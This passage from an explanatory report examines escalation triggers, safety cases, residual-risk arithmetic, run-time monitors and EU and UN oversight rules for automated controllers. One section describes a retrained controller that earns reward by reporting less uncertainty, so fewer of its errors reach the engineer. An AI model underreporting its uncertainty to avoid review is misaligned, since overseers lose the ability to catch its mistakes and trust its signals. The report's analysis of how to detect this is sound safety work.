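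An update to the controller can also make the map inaccurate. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but make them at low signal values, where the old one was reliable. The designer can detect this by running both versions on a fixed set of episodes and comparing the results case by case. Jarmak recommends matched comparisons because they leave less uncertainty than comparing two averages. They also show losses that don't appear in an average, such as the 2% of attacks that Claude Code's improved classifier newly missed. Chatrath and colleagues require a new qualification test after any material change to the agent, its tools or its environment. Apollo Research similarly plans, in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), to repeat its tests when a developer releases a new monitor or when the agents become riskier.

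A trigger decays most deceptively when training rewards the controller for a low signal. Suppose the waterworks retrains the pump controller with a reward for every change it makes without escalating to the engineer. The controller can earn the reward by making safer changes or by reporting less uncertainty about the same ones. Engineers can cause the same problem without such a reward by trying several versions of the controller and keeping the one that escalates least.

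| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Changes escalated | 1,000 | 400 |
| Mistakes among escalated changes | 38 | 12 |
| Changes made alone | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Mistakes among changes made alone | 9 | 35 |

In this invented case, the controller still makes 47 mistakes after escalations fall by 60%, but the engineer finds fewer of them, and the error rate among unreviewed changes rises from 0.1% to 0.36%. Someone who tracked only escalations and the mistakes found could take this for progress. Jarmak describes the general pattern, in which a proxy score keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked, and advises watching the relationship between the two.

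For the pump, that means checking whether the audited error rate falls along with the signal. An audit of 1,000 unreviewed changes would find about one mistake before retraining and three or four afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. An audit of 5,000 would find about 5 and 18, which is a much clearer difference. The waterworks can get an earlier warning by keeping a second signal, such as the reading from an independent flow meter, out of both the training and the choice between versions. If the controller's own uncertainty falls sharply but the flow meter shows as many abnormal readings as before, the engineer should resume checking those changes until the audits are complete.

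## Assurance in safety-critical systems

Suppose the waterworks installs its trigger to spare the engineer from checking every change, and keeps a float switch that shuts the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. If the trigger misses a bad change, the waterworks may lose some electricity or damage a pump, but the switch prevents a flood. Now suppose a manager removes the switch, on the grounds that the trigger catches 99% of dangerous changes. The trigger's software is the same, but people living below the tank now depend on it to prevent a flood.

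Safety engineers say they *take credit* for a trigger when the argument for the system's safety relies on it. It is then not enough for the trigger to perform well on average. Before the waterworks relies on the trigger, it needs evidence for an upper limit on how often a particular harm occurs. The protection also includes everything the trigger depends on, including the sensors, the network and the engineer's rota. If the link to the engineer is down 2% of the time and the pump acts alone during those periods, a miss rate of 1% rises to almost 3%.

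### The safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a credited trigger needs at least six claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal responds to the hazards | Tests of the signal on each listed hazard | A stuck level sensor that leaves the signal normal |
| The map from signal to error cost is valid in the stated conditions | Held-out data and random audits from those conditions | A new district joins the network |
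| The alert arrives in time | Measured times, including the wait in the queue | A power cut makes every site ask at once |
| The human can decide correctly | Catch rate on errors planted in normal work | The engineer sees only the faulty reading |
| The fallback is safe | Tests in which nobody answers | The tank keeps filling during the wait |
| Changes are controlled | A record of versions, with tests repeated after each change | A retrained controller reports less uncertainty |

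Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for a gap in another. An accurate signal is no protection if the engineer gets the alert after the tank has overflowed. Companies often take the claim about the human for granted. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but only if the system is deliberately designed for it and there is a substantive argument that the system as built achieves it.

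UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case from the developer and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark for performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For the pump, the audited miss rate could be such an indicator. If the safety case claims a miss rate of at most 1% and audits find 3%, the claim is false, even if no flood has happened.

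The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for assuring the learned parts of a system. It starts from the whole system's hazards and derives safety requirements for the learned component. The developer then needs evidence about data, training, verification and deployment, and the team that trains the model must not have access to the verification data. For the pump's trigger, a requirement might be to flag 99% of the changes that would overflow the tank, at least two minutes beforehand. A requirement of 97% accuracy would be inadequate because it doesn't refer to any hazard. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, including what it does outside its intended operating conditions.

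Testing the signal on each listed hazard misses any that nobody has listed. The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a sensor or learned component reaches its limits or a person misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain its method in *Closing the gaps*. Developers search for *triggering conditions*, situations that expose a weakness in the system (the term is unrelated to escalation triggers). They address each one by changing the design or restricting where the system operates, then argue that the undiscovered ones are rare enough. Low sun is a known triggering condition for a camera, while a cyclist carrying a large mirror may be one that developers haven't discovered.

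Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for "rare enough". They use the term *assurance uncertainty* for doubt about the argument itself, including whether its evidence is valid and whether it will stay valid as the system and its surroundings change. They expect this doubt to grow as systems become more complex.

### How much danger remains

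Let *λ* be the rate at which the controller makes dangerous errors, *m* the share of these that the trigger misses, and *h* the share of escalated errors that the human fails to stop, either by approving them or by answering too late. Errors that the trigger misses go straight through, at a rate of *λm*. The trigger escalates the rest, and the human lets through *λ*(1 − *m*)*h*. The residual hazard rate is the sum of the two:

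*λ*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*].

With 0.001 dangerous errors an hour, *m* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.1, the rate of uncaught dangerous errors is 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.099), or about 0.00011 an hour. A machine that runs all year would let through about one dangerous error, compared with nearly nine if nobody checked.

The human reviewer's misses account for 91% of the remaining rate. A perfect trigger would lower the rate only to 0.0001, while halving the reviewer's miss rate would lower it to 0.00006. If the reviewer were as inattentive as the Claude Code testers, who missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, the rate would be 0.00087, not much better than with no trigger.

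IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failure each time, for functions needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
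| 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The controller needs its safeguard about nine times a year, so the hourly column applies. The residual rate of 0.00011 per hour is 11 times the upper limit for level 1, the least demanding level. The comparison is rough, because the bands limit failures of the safety function itself, while 0.00011 is the rate of dangerous errors that get past it. Meeting the limit would not be enough to qualify for a level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and test the function. It does so because software faults are design mistakes that testing may not reveal.

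The formula also leaves out errors caused by asking a human. The remote worker turned a Waymo car's correct decision into a dangerous one by telling it that a school bus had no active signals. Suppose a controller makes 100 decisions an hour and its trigger raises false alarms on 1% of them, so a human answers one unnecessary question an hour. If one such answer in 10,000 turns a safe decision into a dangerous one, that adds 0.0001 dangerous decisions an hour and nearly doubles the total. A safety case therefore has to limit false alarms as well as misses.

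### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The calculation is accurate only if *m* is measured on errors like those that occur in use. A carmaker might measure *m* by injecting thousands of planning faults and find that the trigger misses 1%. On the road, though, a fifth of the dangerous errors might occur because mud on a camera hides an obstacle. If the trigger uses the same camera, it will miss all of those. The true miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%, and the residual rate rises from 0.00011 to 0.00029 an hour.

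A better operator can't fix this, because the decision never reaches the operator. With a perfect operator, the original estimate would be 0.00001 per hour, while the true rate would be 0.00021, about 20 times higher. Even if something else alerted a remote operator, they would probably miss the obstacle too, because they would be looking through the muddy camera.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe one in an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When murky water blurs a sonar image, the obstacle detector may miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, and its distance estimate is likely to be meaningless too. They conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the confidence in one part by the confidence in another, and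 must model how the parts depend on each other.

Independence matters most where one safeguard is meant to back up another, as a trigger is meant to back up the controller. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and harm requires both to fail, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, but the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100 if they always fail together. Independence matters much less when a system is safe only if several assumptions all hold. For five assumptions that each hold with 99% probability, multiplying gives a 95.1% chance that all of them hold, and the worst possible dependence lowers this only to 95%.

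IEC 61508 accounts for shared causes of failure with a *beta factor*, an estimate of the share of failures that affect both safeguards at once. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and 5% of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 6 times in 10,000, six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A designer can reduce the share by giving the trigger its own sensor, power supply and training data.

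### A simple monitor that can take over

*Run-time assurance* avoids some of these problems by using a much simpler monitor. While a complicated controller runs the machine, the monitor checks whether the machine is still within limits from which a safe controller can recover. If not, the monitor switches control to the safe controller. The Simplex architecture is an early version.

The waterworks' tank overflows at 4 metres, and the water can rise by at most 2 millimetres a second. The monitor reads the level every 10 seconds and the inlet valve takes 100 seconds to close, so the water could rise another 22 centimetres after a reading before the valve shuts. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the monitor has to start closing the valve at a reading of 4 − 0.22 − 0.05, or 3.73 metres. As long as the assumptions about the inflow, valve and sensor are true, the tank can't overflow,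 whatever the pump controller does.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods, describes an arrangement in which a monitor can trigger a switch from the complex function to a recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need assurance that matches the severity of the hazard. The complex function can have weaker evidence because the other parts limit what it can do.

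| | Run-time monitor | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A limit that engineers wrote in advance | Patterns that came before past errors |
| What it does | Switches to a safe controller | Asks a human |
| Main evidence | A proof, or thorough tests, under stated assumptions | Error rates on past cases |
| Typical failure | A false assumption, such as a valve that sticks | A hazard unlike the training data |
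| Where it fits | Overflow, overload, or collision with a detected object | Misread scenes and ambiguous instructions |

The trigger and the monitor work well together. If the trigger asks the engineer about any doubtful change once the tank reaches 3.5 metres, the engineer has at least 115 seconds to answer before the monitor closes the valve. A late or wrong answer may interrupt the supply, but it won't cause a flood. The monitor needs its own level sensor, though, or one stuck reading could disable both.

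A safety proof applies only while its assumptions hold, so Ruchkin and colleagues propose checking those assumptions while the system runs. In their example, engineers use a verification tool to prove before launch that an underwater vehicle tracking a pipeline will neither hit an obstacle nor lose the pipeline. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as its model predicts and that the perception system measures the distance to the pipeline within a fixed error. A strong current or dirty water could make these assumptions false. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and these estimates are then combined using a logical formula.

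The result is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. To avoid needless alarms, the formula should include only the assumptions that matter at the moment. When the vehicle has detected an obstacle, for example, the formula can leave out the assumption that it hasn't missed one. The printed formula does the reverse, contrary to the explanation just above it. When the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the formula covers false detections and leaves out missed ones. A monitor built from it would therefore overlook the danger of an unseen obstacle when that danger was relevant, so even a short rule needs independent review.

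The proposal is a position paper, and the team had not yet tested the complete system. It also does not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence falls. The vehicle could switch to a safe controller, but it may first need to identify which assumption has failed, since surfacing might be the right response to a broken sonar but not when the vehicle is under a ship.

### Human oversight in EU law

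The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 that requirement does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 14 contains the requirement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

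- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't require an escalation trigger, but a trigger is one way to alert people to anomalies when the system makes more decisions than they can watch. The article also doesn't set a maximum miss rate or response time, so the *h* in the residual hazard formula has no legal limit. A power grid can't simply halt, so a grid company would presumably have to switch to manual control or a simpler automatic controller.

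The Act requires human oversight in addition to a reliable system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and risk management.

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* doubts that this duty will be easy to enforce and argues that it neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning might satisfy the duty even if an operator who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day keeps approving them without looking.

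Whether the Act covers a trigger can depend on whether anyone relies on it to prevent harm. AI that serves as a safety component of water or electricity supply counts as high-risk. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned trigger that only saves the engineer's time is therefore probably not a safety component while the float switch is in place, but it probably becomes one once the manager removes the switch, even if its maker still describes it as a time-saver.

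| System | How the oversight requirement reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in water or electricity supply | Directly, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a lift or medical device that needs outside assessment | Directly, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot | Through new rules under the EU's machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Through vehicle approval rules | When the Commission adopts them |
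| Coding or purchasing agent | Usually not at all, because it isn't high-risk | None |

The entry for robots reflects another change in 2026, when the EU moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered cars, where Article 14 does not apply directly. Conventus Law, writing about the proposed Act, expected several of its requirements to apply to automated vehicles later, through rules the Commission adopts under vehicle approval law.

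Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The record of changes therefore also matters legally, because a waterworks that redesigns its trigger in 2028 may bring it under the Act.

Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then. Until one on human oversight appears, a company has to justify its own choice of catch rate, response time and fallback.

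### UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, countries meeting under the United Nations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, in two identical sets under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that lets a vehicle produced in one member country be sold in the others without further controls. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The rules are not yet in force. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. The 1958 version will bind every member that has not objected or declined to apply it (United Nations, 2026).

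The rules largely leave numerical performance requirements to the manufacturer. UN News (2026) lists the main duties: an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, credible test methods, a demonstration that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements and prescribed no technology. A manufacturer could therefore use a learned trigger, but would have to defend the trigger's miss rate in the safety case.

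The rules on handover separate systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. It must also record data about safety-related events, which could help investigators determine whether a request came too late or a person ignored it.

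A draft amendment from May 2026 would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the regulation's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the drafting. The proposed phrase is arguably more accurate, because the cars that stalled in San Francisco had reduced their own risk of a collision but delayed an ambulance.

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, normally requires a car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. In this manoeuvre, the car decelerates at no more than about 4 metres per second squared until it stops. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during the wait and another 113 while stopping. It could therefore stop before reaching a lane closure that it detected 450 metres away, even if the driver never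 responded. A closure detected at 400 metres would require earlier or harder braking.

The new rules are less settled on this point. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 experts recommended leaving out an explanatory passage until the next phase of work, because the drafting group had not fully explored how fallback differs between vehicles with and without a fallback user. It gives January 2029 as the deadline for that phase's final draft amendments. For now, manufacturers have to work out for themselves when stopping in a lane is safe enough.

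### Whether a learned trigger can earn credit

The cautious view is that a company may install a learned trigger but should assume in its safety calculation that the trigger catches nothing. The other safeguards must then make the system safe without it. IEC 61508 tends to support this view. The software part of its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

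There are good technical reasons for this caution. Ruchkin and colleagues observe that advanced monitors often depend on the same models of the machine and its perception that engineers are trying to validate. Burton and McDermid describe a kind of ignorance in which the system has no indication that its knowledge is incomplete, and say that resolving it requires measures outside the system. A trigger trained on the controller's own data hardly counts as an outside measure. A conformal guarantee doesn't solve the problem either, because it holds only on average, over cases like those used for calibration. Giving a trigger credit for safety can also weaken the rest of the design, as it did when the manager removed the float switch.

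The argument for crediting learned triggers in a safety case is that some hazards have no simple monitor. Nobody can write a short, verifiable rule that recognises every cyclist, as engineers can for the water level in a tank. Safety cases already take credit for human reviewers, whose miss rates are often high and seldom measured. In Anthropic's test, a learned classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, so crediting only the people would have meant crediting the weaker safeguard. AMLAS also exists because engineers want a disciplined way to make safety claims about learned components. And if a trigger is left out of the safety case, a company has less reason to audit it or retest it after an update.

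There is much less disagreement when the claim is modest. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30 independent dangerous cases without a miss to claim that a trigger's miss rate is below 10%, and about 300 to claim that it is below 1%. Both are realistic for many systems. If the human reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous cases escalated to them, claiming a trigger miss rate of 10% instead of 1% raises the residual rate only from 0.00011 to 0.00019 an hour, so the company loses little by making the weaker claim.

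Suppose the tank's level monitor fails independently once in every 100 times it is needed. If the trigger and the engineer get no credit, the monitor reduces the rate of dangerous errors by a factor of 100, from 0.001 an hour to 0.00001, which is the upper limit for level 1. Adding the modest claim for the trigger and the engineer reduces the rate by a further factor of about five, to 0.0000019, comfortably within the band. It therefore makes sense for the waterworks to work on the monitor first, and to credit the trigger only for hazards on which someone has tested it and only where it doesn't share a sensor with the controller.

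At the dark junction, the car has no equivalent of the level monitor to detect a cyclist its sensors have missed. If the operator does not count the learned trigger as a safeguard there, it has to reduce the danger instead by adding a different kind of sensor, lowering the car's speed, or keeping the car out of areas without power. If it does count the trigger, it has to show that the trigger responds to cyclists the car has overlooked, which is the kind of error that signals based on the car's own confidence are worst at detecting.
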